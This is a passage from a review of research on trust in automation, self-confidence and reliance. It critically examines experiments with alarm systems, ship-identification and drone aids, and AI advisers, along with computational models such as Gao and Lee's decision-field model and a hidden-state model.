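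The confidence ratings also differ in meaning. Wiczorek and Meyer's ratings may include the alarm system's abilities, so they aren't evidence of misplaced blame. Gegoff and colleagues found no difference in confidence, but this doesn't show that people's belief in their own ability was stable, because someone can be equally sure of each choice while giving the aid more or less of the credit. The chess and truss experiments measured belief in one's own ability more directly, and their results conflict on whether a poor aid lowers it.

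## Experiments on whether self-confidence decides reliance

A change in an operator's self-confidence affects their performance mainly if it changes how much they rely on the automation. Under the confidence-versus-trust rule, if two operators trust an aid equally, the less confident one should use it more. Experiments that measured both trust and self-confidence have had mixed results. In one experiment with alarm systems, trust predicted reliance but self-confidence didn't. In others, where people chose whether to switch an aid on, self-confidence was often the better predictor.

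### Alarm systems better and worse than the person

In Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment, the product pictures showed vertical bars whose lengths tended to differ between intact and faulty products. The lengths overlapped, so nobody could get every product right. The researchers used d′ ("d-prime"), a score from signal detection theory, to measure how well people told the two apart. A d′ of 0 means guessing. Someone who leans towards neither answer is right about 69% of the time when d′ is 1 and 84% of the time when it is 2.

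Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79 (about 81% correct). The better alarm system had a d′ of 2.6 (90% correct) and the poorer one 1.05 (70%). After 80 practice trials with one of the systems, each student used it for 200 more. They gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and more points improved their chances in a cash lottery.

Neither group of students followed whichever was more accurate, themselves or the system. If they had, those with the better system would have reached 2.6, and those with the poorer system would have ignored it and stayed at 1.79. In the table, compliance and reliance on the all-clear measure how far students shifted their criterion towards the system's cues.

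| | Better system, feedback | Better system, no feedback | Poorer system, feedback | Poorer system, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Confidence in decisions (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Compliance with alarms | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance on the all-clear | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| d′ of final decisions | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

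Without outcome feedback, students with the better system did not do significantly better than students working alone. This fits the rule fairly well, because after practice they rated their trust in the system at 3.35, close to the average of 3.48 for confidence in unaided decisions, although the system was clearly more accurate than they were.

The results for the poorer system do not fit the rule. Students' trust in it after practice averaged 2.53, well below their self-confidence, so they should have ignored it. They still followed its cues to some extent and made worse decisions than they had alone.

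The effect of feedback is also hard to reconcile with the rule. Feedback made students follow the systems' cues more, but it did not raise their trust, and their confidence was higher with it. However, students may have counted the system's abilities when they rated their confidence.

The ratings that students gave before the main block avoid this problem. Trust predicted reliance on the all-clear (r = .31) and the d′ of final decisions (r = .32), but not compliance with alarms. Confidence in unaided decisions predicted none of the three. This comparison probably overstates the influence of trust, because it pools students who had different systems. The better system raised both trust and reliance, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no influence. And with 80 students, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect of self-confidence.

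Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel that both should contribute, however good each is. They cite research in which even experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice. Their own experiment didn't test this explanation.

It can also be sensible to follow a weaker aid to some extent, because its cues are still evidence. When the poorer system shows a red cue, the odds that the product is faulty are 7 to 3. If the system's errors are unrelated to the student's, signal detection theory implies that the student should shift their criterion by ln(7/3)/1.79, or about 0.5. The same calculation gives an ideal shift of ln(9)/1.79, or about 1.2, for the better system. On average, students with the poorer system shifted by 0.2 to 0.6, and students with the better system and feedback shifted by 1.1 to 1.2, so both groups gave the cues roughly the right weight.

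If students had applied these shifts consistently and judged the pictures as well as before, the poorer system would have raised their d′ to about 2.0, but it fell to 1.6. They may have looked at the pictures less carefully once they had a cue, they may have become tired, or the system's errors may have overlapped with theirs. Still, a rule that assigns the whole task to either the person or the machine doesn't describe what these students did or what would have been best.

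### Choosing whether to switch an aid on

The rule might work better when people have to choose between the two. Colleen Patton studied such choices in three experiments for a 2023 dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*.

In the first experiment, about 150 students matched package barcodes while watching a truck fill with packages. Once the truck was full, they had three seconds to dispatch it. An aid displayed the word "DISPATCH" to signal that the truck was full, and it was correct for 13 of 15 trucks. After trying the tasks with and without the aid, students chose whether to have it for a whole block. They made this choice once with easy barcodes and once with difficult ones.

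Self-confidence was highest among students who never switched the aid on and lowest among those who switched it on both times. Trust was lower among students who never used the aid, but it did not differ between those who used it once and those who used it twice.

Making the barcodes harder did not change students' use of the aid, which between 55% and 60% switched on at either level of difficulty. Self-confidence also hardly changed (6.55 and 6.33 on a ten-point scale), although barcode accuracy fell from 93% to 81%, truck accuracy fell from 63% to 57%, and students reported a heavier workload. Patton notes that people often overestimate how well they do on hard tasks. A simpler reason is that the self-confidence question was about dispatching trucks, not about the barcodes, which had become harder.

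On average, students' self-confidence was about one point higher than their trust in the aid, but they chose to use the aid more than half the time. The two scales may not match, and neither rating reflects the extra time the aid gave students to look at barcodes, which was another reason to use it. Students who first did the task by hand used the aid more often than those who started with it, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups.

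The other two experiments made the automated task itself harder. Participants steered a ship around a screen and tried to identify which other ship was hunting or shadowing them. An aid highlighted ships that it classified as hostile. In the second experiment, 50 people faced between 5 and 20 other ships. They were right 26% of the time alone and 43% with the aid. In the last eight trials, they could choose whether to switch the aid on.

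Participants used the aid on 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20, but the overall difference across the four difficulty levels was not significant. People who trusted the aid more than themselves tended to use it more, though this correlation was just short of statistical significance (r = .27, p = .06). How well people did alone was unrelated to how often they used the aid. Participants rated their self-confidence only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether it fell as the number of ships increased.

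In the third experiment, 86 people rated themselves and the aid after each block in which they could choose. One group faced 2 ships and then 15, and the other faced 28 and then 15, so the table gives two ratings for 15 ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 and 2.31 | 2.17 |
| Trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 and 3.34 | 3.49 |
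| Trials on which people used the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

With 15 ships rather than 2, self-confidence was lower, trust was the same and use of the aid was much higher, as the rule predicts. With 28 ships, accuracy was lower still, but self-confidence and use were almost the same as with 15. Making a task more difficult therefore seems to increase use only when the task becomes clearly harder and the difficulty is in the part that the aid helps with.

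Across all choices, use of the automation correlated .32 with trust minus self-confidence, −.28 with self-confidence alone and .12 with trust alone. These figures combine easy and hard blocks, so they partly reflect the effect of difficulty on both self-confidence and use. Among people facing 28 ships, the correlation between self-confidence and use was only −.09. With 2 ships, the difference between trust and self-confidence didn't predict use either.

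Patton also fitted a statistical model that included both the ratings and the number of ships. Each additional point of self-confidence lowered the odds of using the aid by about 36%. The number of ships separately predicted use, so lower self-confidence doesn't fully explain why people used the aid more when the task was harder. Trust had no significant effect in this model.

### Why the experiments might disagree

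Patton attributes the conflict with Wiczorek and Meyer's results to the kind of decision being made, which is plausible. Someone deciding whether to switch an aid on has to consider whether they need help. Once a cue is on the screen, taking it into account takes no effort, so even a confident person may do it.

The studies also differ in when participants rated their confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer's students rated their confidence in their unaided decisions before they had used the alarm system. Patton's participants rated themselves after choosing, which in the first experiment was meant to keep the questions from influencing the choice. But the choice could then have affected the ratings, as it could in the pasteurisation plant. Researchers could check this by asking half the participants before the choice and half afterwards.

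### Feedback about the aid or about oneself

If operators compare the automation with themselves, better information about either could help them adjust to a change in reliability. In *Feedback on system or operator performance*, Sarter and Lu (2019) gave one group feedback on the automation's performance and another group feedback on their own performance in a target-identification task. The automation's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

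Feedback on the automation was more effective in helping people promptly update their estimates of its reliability, especially when the change in reliability was large and long-lasting. It did not affect trust ratings or performance. So people can notice that a system has become less reliable without reporting less trust in it or doing the task better.

However, each group had only ten people. With groups that small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. So the experiment is weak evidence that the type of feedback makes no difference to trust or performance. It also provides little evidence about self-confidence, because feedback on people's own performance can raise or lower their self-confidence, depending on how well they expected to do.

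### Confidence in one's own monitoring

Operators can also rely too much on automation by leaving it on without checking it, which researchers call complacency. In a NASA study, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) examined whether confidence protects people against complacency. The 30 participants were mostly training for a private pilot's licence, and none had flown more than 110 hours.

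Participants in Prinzel's experiment first spent half an hour watching pairs of lines on a screen and pressing a key when the lines were slightly taller than usual. Then they rated how confident they were in their ability to do this. Prinzel divided them into a more confident half and a less confident half, which had performed about equally.

A week later, the participants did three tasks based on flying. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, managed fuel levels, and watched engine gauges for malfunctions. Automation corrected most malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. It always corrected 14 out of 16 for some participants, while for others the number alternated between 14 and 9.

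The more confident participants were better at catching the malfunctions, averaging 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the less confident. The less confident participants did worst when the automation's reliability was constant, and Prinzel concludes that only they became complacent.

Participants could also hand the joystick task to automation when the work became harder. None of the more confident participants did, but 87% of the less confident did. The more confident participants then rated their workload higher. Prinzel calls self-confidence a "double-edged sword" for this reason, and writes that the less confident group performed better under high workload. But the study doesn't report separate detection scores for high workload, so it is hard to tell how large that advantage was.

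In the confidence-versus-trust rule, self-confidence means confidence in doing the task by hand, which is different from confidence in monitoring the automation. A pilot who is sure of noticing an autopilot failure but unsure of landing in a strong crosswind without the autopilot would leave it on and watch it closely. A pilot with the opposite beliefs might switch it off, or leave it on and miss a fault. Prinzel's questionnaire measured confidence in monitoring, so it can't show whether people refused help with the joystick because they were confident in their manual control.

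The two halves were equally skilled at the monitoring task, so skill at spotting lines doesn't explain the results. But people who are confident in their ability to concentrate may also be more conscientious or more motivated, and either trait could lead them to watch the gauges more closely and do the joystick task themselves.

### Measured and manipulated self-confidence

Researchers can randomly assign people to a good or a poor aid, but they usually measure people's self-confidence without trying to change it. Confident and unconfident people differ in other ways too, so a correlation between self-confidence and reliance doesn't show how changing someone's self-confidence would affect their reliance.

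Correlations are stronger when comparing decisions by the same kind of participant, but the evidence about cause is no clearer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 decisions by 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from an AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. But as with the chess puzzles, a hard case could both lower people's confidence and lead them to accept advice.

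Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar pattern when 121 people predicted share price movements. When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted its prediction 42% of the time if their confidence was below the median and 23% if it was above. The researchers estimate that changing people's confidence at the right moments could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. This estimate assumes that an intervention would produce the whole difference between confident and unconfident decisions, but the researchers did not change anyone's confidence.

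The experiment did randomly vary how accurate people were told the AI was. When people were confident in their decisions, they accepted its advice 16% of the time if told it was 51% accurate and 30% if told it was 80% accurate. When they were not confident, the figures were 40% and 45%. People who were unsure of their answers apparently paid less attention to the AI's stated accuracy. This resembles the finding from the colour task that trust followed reliability more closely among self-confident participants.

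*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that self-confidence alone had a mixed relationship with delegating tasks to an AI. When the analysis accounted for people's beliefs about the AI, more self-confident people delegated less, but those beliefs had the stronger effect. Reliance can also affect self-confidence. Colombatto and colleagues found that self-confidence rose more among people randomly assigned to receive AI advice than among people who worked without it.

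In the third experiment, Patton tried to change how difficult a task seemed without changing the task itself. A task with 15 ships should seem hard after one with 2 ships and easy after one with 28. But the two groups rated the difficulty of 15 ships about equally, so the comparison can't show whether perceived difficulty affects use of the aid. Changing the number of ships did alter self-confidence, but it also altered how much help people needed. Even someone who judged their own ability perfectly would have had good reason to use the aid more with more ships.

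Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, came closer to testing directly whether self-confidence decides reliance. They tried several ways of bringing people's confidence in each decision into line with their accuracy. When people made predictions without an AI, two methods worked: asking them to consider why the opposite answer might be right, and showing them how well their confidence had matched their results. In a further experiment with AI advice, people whose confidence the researchers had calibrated rejected correct advice less often and performed better than a comparison group, but they did not accept incorrect advice any less often.

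This is better evidence that self-confidence influences reliance, because the researchers intervened on it. The result also suggests that calibration worked by lowering people's confidence in general, which would make them accept more advice of every kind. They would then reject less good advice, but would not accept less bad advice. If calibration had helped people recognise which of their answers were right, they should have become better at rejecting bad advice too. Still, these methods change more than confidence, because considering the opposite answer makes people think harder about the case, and seeing their past results gives them new information about their skill.

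A cleaner experiment could vary how often people receive positive or negative feedback while they practise alone. In the research on performance estimates described earlier, this changed how well people thought they were doing but not how well they did. If everyone then received the same aid and the same information about it, the rule predicts that those who had received more negative feedback would use the aid more.

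## Mathematical models of trust, self-confidence and reliance

The confidence-versus-trust rule predicts which option an operator will choose, but not how long they will take to switch after the automation gets better or worse. Several researchers have written equations that predict both, step by step. These equations require an assumption about whether the automation's reliability can affect self-confidence, and the researchers have made different assumptions.

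### How a preference builds up until the operator switches

Gao and Lee started from decision field theory, a mathematical account of how people deliberate under uncertainty, and extended it to operators who choose between automatic and manual control again and again. In their model, operators form beliefs about how capable each option is. Trust gradually follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence gradually follows the belief about manual control. The operator's preference for automation, P, is trust minus self-confidence. If the operator can see both capabilities perfectly, it changes like this:

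P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × [C_A(n − 1) − C_M(n − 1)] + noise

C_A and C_M are the capabilities of automatic and manual control, and s is the weight the operator gives to new evidence. An operator in automatic mode takes over only when P falls below −θ, and one in manual mode returns to automation only when P rises above θ.

In this invented example, the automation's capability is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the operator's is 0.6. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.2. The table uses Gao and Lee's values for s (0.5) and θ (0.27), and leaves out the noise.

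| Steps since the fault | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.900 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.288 |
| Self-confidence | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Preference for automation | 0.300 | −0.050 | −0.225 | −0.312 |
| Control mode | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Manual |

Self-confidence exceeds trust after one step, so an operator who followed the plain rule would take over then. The threshold delays the switch by two more steps. If the fault had cut the automation's capability only to 0.4, the preference would have settled at −0.2, short of the threshold. Unless random variation pushed the preference further, the operator would have kept using automation that performed worse than they could.

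Operators take longer to return to repaired automation. If the preference has settled at −0.4 and the automation's capability goes back to 0.9, the operator needs five steps to switch back, because the preference is approaching 0.30, only just above the threshold. This assumes the operator can see the repair while in manual control. If they can't, their belief about the automation moves back towards its initial level, and they may switch back because of what they originally expected.

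### What the fit to the pasteurisation plant shows

Gao and Lee compared 100 simulated operators with the people in See's pasteurisation experiment. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between automatic and manual control. Correlations between simulated and actual ratings ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence.

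They chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, and also reported how the fit changed when they altered one value at a time. For the group that heard informative sounds and had manual faults first, the fit was 79%. It dropped to 6% without a threshold and to 4% with a threshold of 0.7, but was still 77% when they set s to 1, so that trust and self-confidence followed beliefs immediately.

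These results are good evidence for a threshold, which produces the long stretches in one mode that See observed. They provide little information about how quickly trust and self-confidence change, because the model contains two delays, one in forming beliefs and another in turning beliefs into trust and self-confidence, and either can produce a gradual response without the other.

The model's success with self-confidence is also less informative than the correlations suggest. Gao and Lee set the initial belief in manual control 0.3 below the initial belief in the automation, so self-confidence could rise once the simulated operators took over. The model can therefore reproduce the rise that See found without ruling out the comparison prediction.

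### Adding an effect of reliability on self-confidence

In Gao and Lee's equations, the automation's capability doesn't directly affect self-confidence. Making self-confidence move towards C_M + k(C_A − C_M), instead of towards C_M, would add such an effect. A positive k, which pulls self-confidence towards the automation's capability, represents the joint-results prediction. A negative k represents the comparison prediction, and a k of zero represents the own-skill prediction. With this change, the preference moves towards (1 − k)(C_A − C_M).

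The next table applies this to the invented fault, with the same s and θ, for an operator who had used the automation long enough for their ratings to settle.

| Value of k | Self-confidence before the fault | Self-confidence once it settles again | Preference settles at | Operator takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (joint results) | 0.72 | 0.44 | −0.24 | Never |
| 0 (own skill) | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 | After 3 steps |
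| −0.4 (comparison) | 0.48 | 0.76 | −0.56 | After 2 steps |

The operator in the first row still rates themselves well above the automation, at 0.44 against 0.20, but the gap is too small to make them take over. A loss of self-confidence can therefore keep people using bad automation even if they never think it is better than they are.

Researchers couldn't detect this effect from operators' choices alone and would also need ratings of self-confidence. Dividing the preference by 1 − k shows that the operator in the first row, who has lost self-confidence, makes exactly the same choices as one whose self-confidence never changes but who is more reluctant to switch, with a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.27.

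### Hidden states in an obstacle game

In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) modeled trust and self-confidence as influencing each other and estimated from data how strongly they do so. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk steered a penguin across the screen as fast as they could while avoiding six obstacles. Before each of ten trials, they chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant". After each trial, they rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded 27 people who seemed to be dragging the penguin across without trying to avoid the obstacles, which left 340 participants.

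The assistant multiplied the player's mouse input by a fixed number from a low range (0.7 to 0.9), a middle range (1.0 to 1.2) or a high range (1.3 to 1.5), and the number moved to a different range after the fifth trial. Players weren't told any of this. Multiplying by 1.0 left the input unchanged, while a number below 1.0 damped it, which might help someone who oversteers and hinder someone who was already playing well.

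The model assumes that on each trial a player is in one of four states, a combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence. Researchers can't see these states directly, so they estimate them from what players do and report. Two sets of probabilities connect the states to the data:

- Transition probabilities give the chance that trust or self-confidence will be high on the next trial. They depend on the player's current state, the assistant's range, whether the player had more, fewer or as many collisions as before, and whether they were faster or slower.
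- Observation probabilities give the chance that a player in a given state uses the assistant, and the chance that they give a high self-confidence rating. Ratings count as high if they are above the median.

The estimated chance of using the assistant was as follows.

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| High self-confidence | 10% | 89% |
| Low self-confidence | 51% | 50% |

Use of the assistant closely followed trust among confident players, but trust made no difference among unconfident players. This doesn't fit the rule that people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, because under that rule someone with high trust and low self-confidence should nearly always accept help.

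The contrast is partly a result of how the researchers defined the states. They fitted the model without the trust ratings, then decided which states to call high trust by assuming that people who trust automation use it more. A strong relationship between trust and use among confident players is therefore expected. When the researchers later compared the estimated states with the trust ratings, the match was better than chance but far from perfect.

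Splitting the ratings at the median could also hide the pattern the rule predicts. Suppose the median rating was 60 for trust and 80 for self-confidence. A player who rated their trust at 65 and self-confidence at 75 would count as having high trust and low self-confidence, but the rule predicts that they would play without the assistant.

### What changed self-confidence in the game

In a regression on the ratings from all the trials, players who hit one obstacle rated their self-confidence about 8 points lower than players who hit none. Those who hit two rated it 15 points lower, and those who hit five about 25 points lower. Collisions had no significant effect on trust. Self-confidence was also about 5 points lower on trials with the assistant on, perhaps because unsure players were more likely to ask for help.

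Poor results were therefore associated with low self-confidence, whether or not the assistant had contributed to them. Differences in skill must explain some of this association, since weaker players hit more obstacles and have good reason to be less confident. The regression also doesn't distinguish collisions that happened while the assistant was on from those that happened while it was off. If people partly blame the assistant for failures, a collision should lower self-confidence less when the assistant is on. Researchers could test this with the existing data.

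In the hidden-state model, self-confidence was more likely to stay at its current level than to change, for every combination of starting state, assistance and performance. The chance of falling from high to low was at most 19%, and the chance of rising from low to high was at most 34%. This fits the flat ratings in most of the colour-task experiments. However, a model with only two levels misses smaller changes, and lasting differences between people can look like stability when one set of probabilities describes everyone.

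### Did unconfident players blame themselves?

When players low in both trust and self-confidence became slower and hit more obstacles, their trust almost always became high on the next trial, with an estimated probability of at least 98% for every range of assistance. Their self-confidence almost always stayed low. Williams and colleagues interpret this as self-blame, which Chong and colleagues had also inferred from their chess experiment.

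There are several reasons to doubt this interpretation. These players' self-confidence was already at the lower of two levels, so the model couldn't show it falling. Self-blame would explain why their trust didn't drop, but it less clearly explains why a worse result would make them trust the assistant more. Some of them may have played that trial without the assistant. The model has no separate input for whether the assistant was on, and a player who did badly without it could reasonably come to trust it more.

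The rise in trust also has almost no direct connection to what players did or reported. If self-confidence stays low, raising trust from low to high changes the expected use of the assistant only from 51% to 50%, and the model doesn't include trust ratings. The researchers' algorithm could infer the rise only indirectly, from other trials. A better test would be to check whether these players' trust ratings went up.

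The estimates don't fit a simple account of blame either. When these players hit more obstacles but finished faster, their trust had a 99.9% chance of staying low with the low and middle ranges of assistance, and a 99.8% chance of rising with the high range. When they improved on both measures, the chance that their trust would rise was 99.8% with the low range, 2% with the middle and 55% with the high. These swings are hard to explain psychologically.

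A more likely reason is that there were too few data. Each player made nine transitions, for a total of 3,060, which the model divides among 72 combinations of state and circumstance. That is an average of about 40 per combination, and presumably far fewer for some. The article also contradicts itself on one point. Its discussion says that when performance worsened with the middle or high range, players with high trust were more than 90% likely to lose it, however confident they were. According to its table of estimates, this was true only of unconfident players. Players high in both trust and self-confidence had at least a 94% chance of keeping their trust.

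### Comparing the model with the confidence-versus-trust rule

Williams and colleagues tested how well their model and the rule could predict whether someone would use the assistant. They measured this by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen trial with the assistant on gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen trial with it off. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The model scored 0.72 and the rule 0.58.

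The comparison gives the model an advantage because the model has 152 adjustable parameters, 144 of them transition probabilities, and the researchers scored it on the same 340 people whose data they had used to set those parameters. The rule, as they tested it, was the difference between two ratings, with nothing to adjust. They also trained the model on half the participants and tested it on the other half, but they reported only a general measure of fit for that test. It remains unclear whether the model would predict new people's choices better than the rule.

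The model also uses each player's earlier choices to estimate their current state, so some of its advantage may come from capturing habit, which Lee and Moray's equation represents with a separate term. A fairer comparison would be with a regression that includes trust, self-confidence, their interaction and the player's previous choice. This regression would have only five parameters, and if it predicted new players' choices equally well, the hidden-state model's 147 additional parameters would be unnecessary.

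The experiment also provides little evidence about reliability itself, because the assistant had no fixed error rate and whether it helped depended on the player. Participants also read a broad definition of self-confidence, "confidence in oneself and in one's powers and abilities", which is closer to general self-esteem than to confidence in steering a penguin.

Neera Jain's group at Purdue University, which built this model, has since simplified its approach. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (Yuh and Jain, 2026) describes a system that taught 40 people to land a simulated drone. The system models self-confidence at three levels, but treats it as independent of the learner's workload and stage of learning. In the model, changes in self-confidence depend on its current level, whether automation assisted with the landing, and whether the feedback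 was positive, neutral or negative.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, leave out self-confidence. Because probabilistic models need a lot of data, they instead fit 12 parameters to each of 16 drivers in a simulator. In their model, a driver uses the automation when trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough, or workload is high enough, with thresholds set for each driver. Most participants' choices depended on trust, perceived risk or both. But the automation drove perfectly throughout, so the study can't show what happens when reliability changes, or whether adding self-confidence would have improved the predictions.

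### A Bayesian model in which the AI cannot affect self-confidence

In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration* (2025), Ding, Pan and colleagues at Beihang University in China presented a model that includes the own-skill prediction. They had 21 people watch five balls move towards a point and choose the one that would arrive first. The task was harder when the balls were due to arrive at nearly the same time. Participants did 100 trials alone, then three blocks of 100 with an AI that was right 90%, 80% or 60% of the time, in random order. In those blocks, they chose a ball, rated their confidence in the choice, saw the AI's recommendation, rated their confidence in the AI and decided whose answer to use. They received feedback after each trial.

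In the model, people perceive how difficult a trial is, but with some error. They are assumed to answer correctly whenever the perceived difficulty is below a certain limit. Their self-confidence is the probability that the true difficulty is below that limit, given how difficult the trial seems:

self-confidence = P(true difficulty < limit | perceived difficulty)

A trial that seems easy produces high self-confidence. How certain a person can be depends on the size of their perceptual error, which the researchers estimated from trials the person did alone. The model calculates self-confidence without using any information about the AI. Confidence in the AI also depends on the trial's difficulty, but it includes an estimate of the AI's error, which people revise after each outcome.

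People then compare what they expect to gain from each option. Using the AI's answer won 30 points if it was right and lost 30 if it was wrong, while using their own answer won or lost 10. If a is the chance that the AI is right and h is the chance that the person is right, the expected gains are 30(2a − 1) and 10(2h − 1).

Under these payoffs, someone who is 75% sure of their own answer expects to gain 5 points from it, but 6 points from an AI that is right 60% of the time. They should therefore use the AI's answer even though they trust themselves more, contrary to the confidence-versus-trust rule. Once the AI's chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, its answer has the higher expected score however sure the person is. High reliance in this experiment could therefore reflect the scoring as much as participants' trust in the AI or confidence in themselves.

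Participants' self-confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the blocks with the best and the worst AI (p = .49), while their confidence in the AI was lower with the worst one (p < .001). This supports the own-skill prediction. The same people used both AIs, whose accuracy differed by 30 percentage points, and feedback gave them a chance to notice the difference. They also rated themselves before seeing the recommendation, which makes the ratings less ambiguous.

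Still, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't detect a difference in confidence in the AI between the 90% and 80% blocks (p = .26). The ratings concern single decisions, so they may not reflect a change in people's opinion of their general ability.

Ding and colleagues also report that the self-confidence calculated by the model didn't depend on the AI's accuracy, and they count this as support for the model. This result isn't independent evidence, because the AI has no effect on self-confidence in the model's equations.

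On 97.6% of trials, the model correctly predicted whose answer people used. However, the researchers chose each person's cut-off to maximize accuracy on the same trials they used to measure it. Predicting that each person always makes their most frequent choice might also score well, particularly for people who nearly always followed the AI. A test on trials not used for fitting would be more convincing.

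Ding and colleagues' rule for learning about the AI is also odd, because it subtracts the person's estimate of the AI's error from the outcome. Under the rule as written, a correct answer would lower confidence in the AI whenever that estimate is above 1. The usual rule compares the outcome with the chance of success the person expected. Li and Steyvers (2026) use the usual rule in *Learning to Trust* to model how 200 people learned to judge an AI from its stated confidence. If someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, a correct answer counts as 0.3 better than expected and a wrong one as 0.7 worse.

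### Do beliefs change a little at a time?

Gao and Lee give new evidence a constant weight. In the standard Bayesian method for learning a fixed success rate, the weight shrinks as experience accumulates. After c correct and f wrong answers, the estimated accuracy is

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

where p₀ is the person's initial estimate and S is the number of earlier trials that this estimate is worth. Suppose someone initially expects an aid to be right 70% of the time, with S = 10. After it gets 90 of 100 answers right, they estimate its accuracy at 88%. If it then drops to 60% and gets 12 of the next 20 right, their estimate is still 84%. Someone who gave each new outcome a constant weight of 10% would typically go from about 90% to about 64% over the same 20 trials.

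The Bayesian formula is therefore a good standard for an aid whose accuracy is fixed. It is a poor standard when the accuracy may change, because an operator with long experience of a reliable system could follow the formula perfectly and still notice a failure far too late.

In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, where the AI's accuracy was fixed within each task, people's beliefs about the AI moved about half as far as this formula prescribes. The same researchers later reanalysed the data, which cover 240 people and 7,200 trials, in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). They found that 67% of the ratings didn't change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as the formula prescribes, though this figure may overstate how closely people follow the formula because it excludes the ratings that didn't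 change.

A person who always moves their rating halfway and a person who moves it all the way half the time would look the same on average, so averages over many people can't show which kind of operator a model should describe. The two would behave differently around a threshold like Gao and Lee's. The person who moves halfway would take over three steps after the fault in the first table, while the other would take over as soon as they responded to the fault, which could be at once or much later.

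Biswas and colleagues point out that a rating can stay the same even when the belief behind it changes, because people may round their answers or not bother to report a small change. The average gap between beliefs and feedback was almost the same for people whose ratings never moved as for everyone else, so their steady ratings can't be explained by their having seen fewer surprises. The participants also rated their self-confidence, and researchers could analyse those ratings in the same way to see whether a flat average comes from many people who never move the slider or from some whose ratings rise while others' fall.

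## Studies of AI assistants and chatbots

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can write a whole plan or argument, which gives users much more to judge than a one-word recommendation. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how working with AI affects people's confidence. Most compared people who had an AI with people who didn't, or kept the AI's accuracy the same for everyone, so they provide only indirect evidence about how changes in an AI's reliability affect self-confidence.

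### Confidence before and after taking advice

In the first of two experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people planned a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. For each event they could ask to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers did not vary the quality of these plans or how confident they sounded.

Participants asked for the plan on 81% of events. People whose confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher had about five times the odds of asking, and people whose self-confidence was one standard deviation higher had about a fifth of the odds. These opposite associations were about equally strong, as the confidence-versus-trust rule predicts if people give the two beliefs equal weight. In Chong and colleagues' chess experiment, self-confidence mattered more than confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues suggest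 that people can judge an AI's quality better from a full plan than from a bare chess move.

People who declined the advice gained more self-confidence from planning the event than people who took it. They may have learned that they could manage alone, or they may have wanted to justify their choice. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because participants chose whether to take the advice.

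The second experiment removed this problem by giving 146 of 300 people, chosen at random, the AI's plan for the second and third events. Nobody received advice for the first or the last. The results don't show a general rise in self-confidence, although the researchers conclude that advice boosts it. People who started with average self-confidence rated themselves no differently afterwards whether or not they had received advice (p = .999). Advice did weaken the link between earlier and later ratings (p = .042). Compared with working alone, it left unsure people slightly more confident and confident people slightly less so, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for someone who started one standard deviation from the average.

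Even this small effect seems to have concerned people's confidence in the plan they had just finished rather than in their own ability. Before the last event, participants who had received advice on the previous two rated themselves no more confident than the others did. However, two pieces of advice may be too few to change how people see their own ability, and planning a dinner party may be little evidence of how well someone can plan a camping trip.

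The advice also made plans look more thorough, which made it harder for people to see what they had missed. Plans written with it covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from the AI's plan for each event, and people with the advice included 18% of these, compared with 25% for people without it.

### Self-confidence moving towards the AI's confidence

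Many AI systems display a confidence figure with each answer, and users may use it to judge how confident to be in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 people who predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. They always gave their own answer, with a confidence between 51% and 100%, before seeing the AI's.

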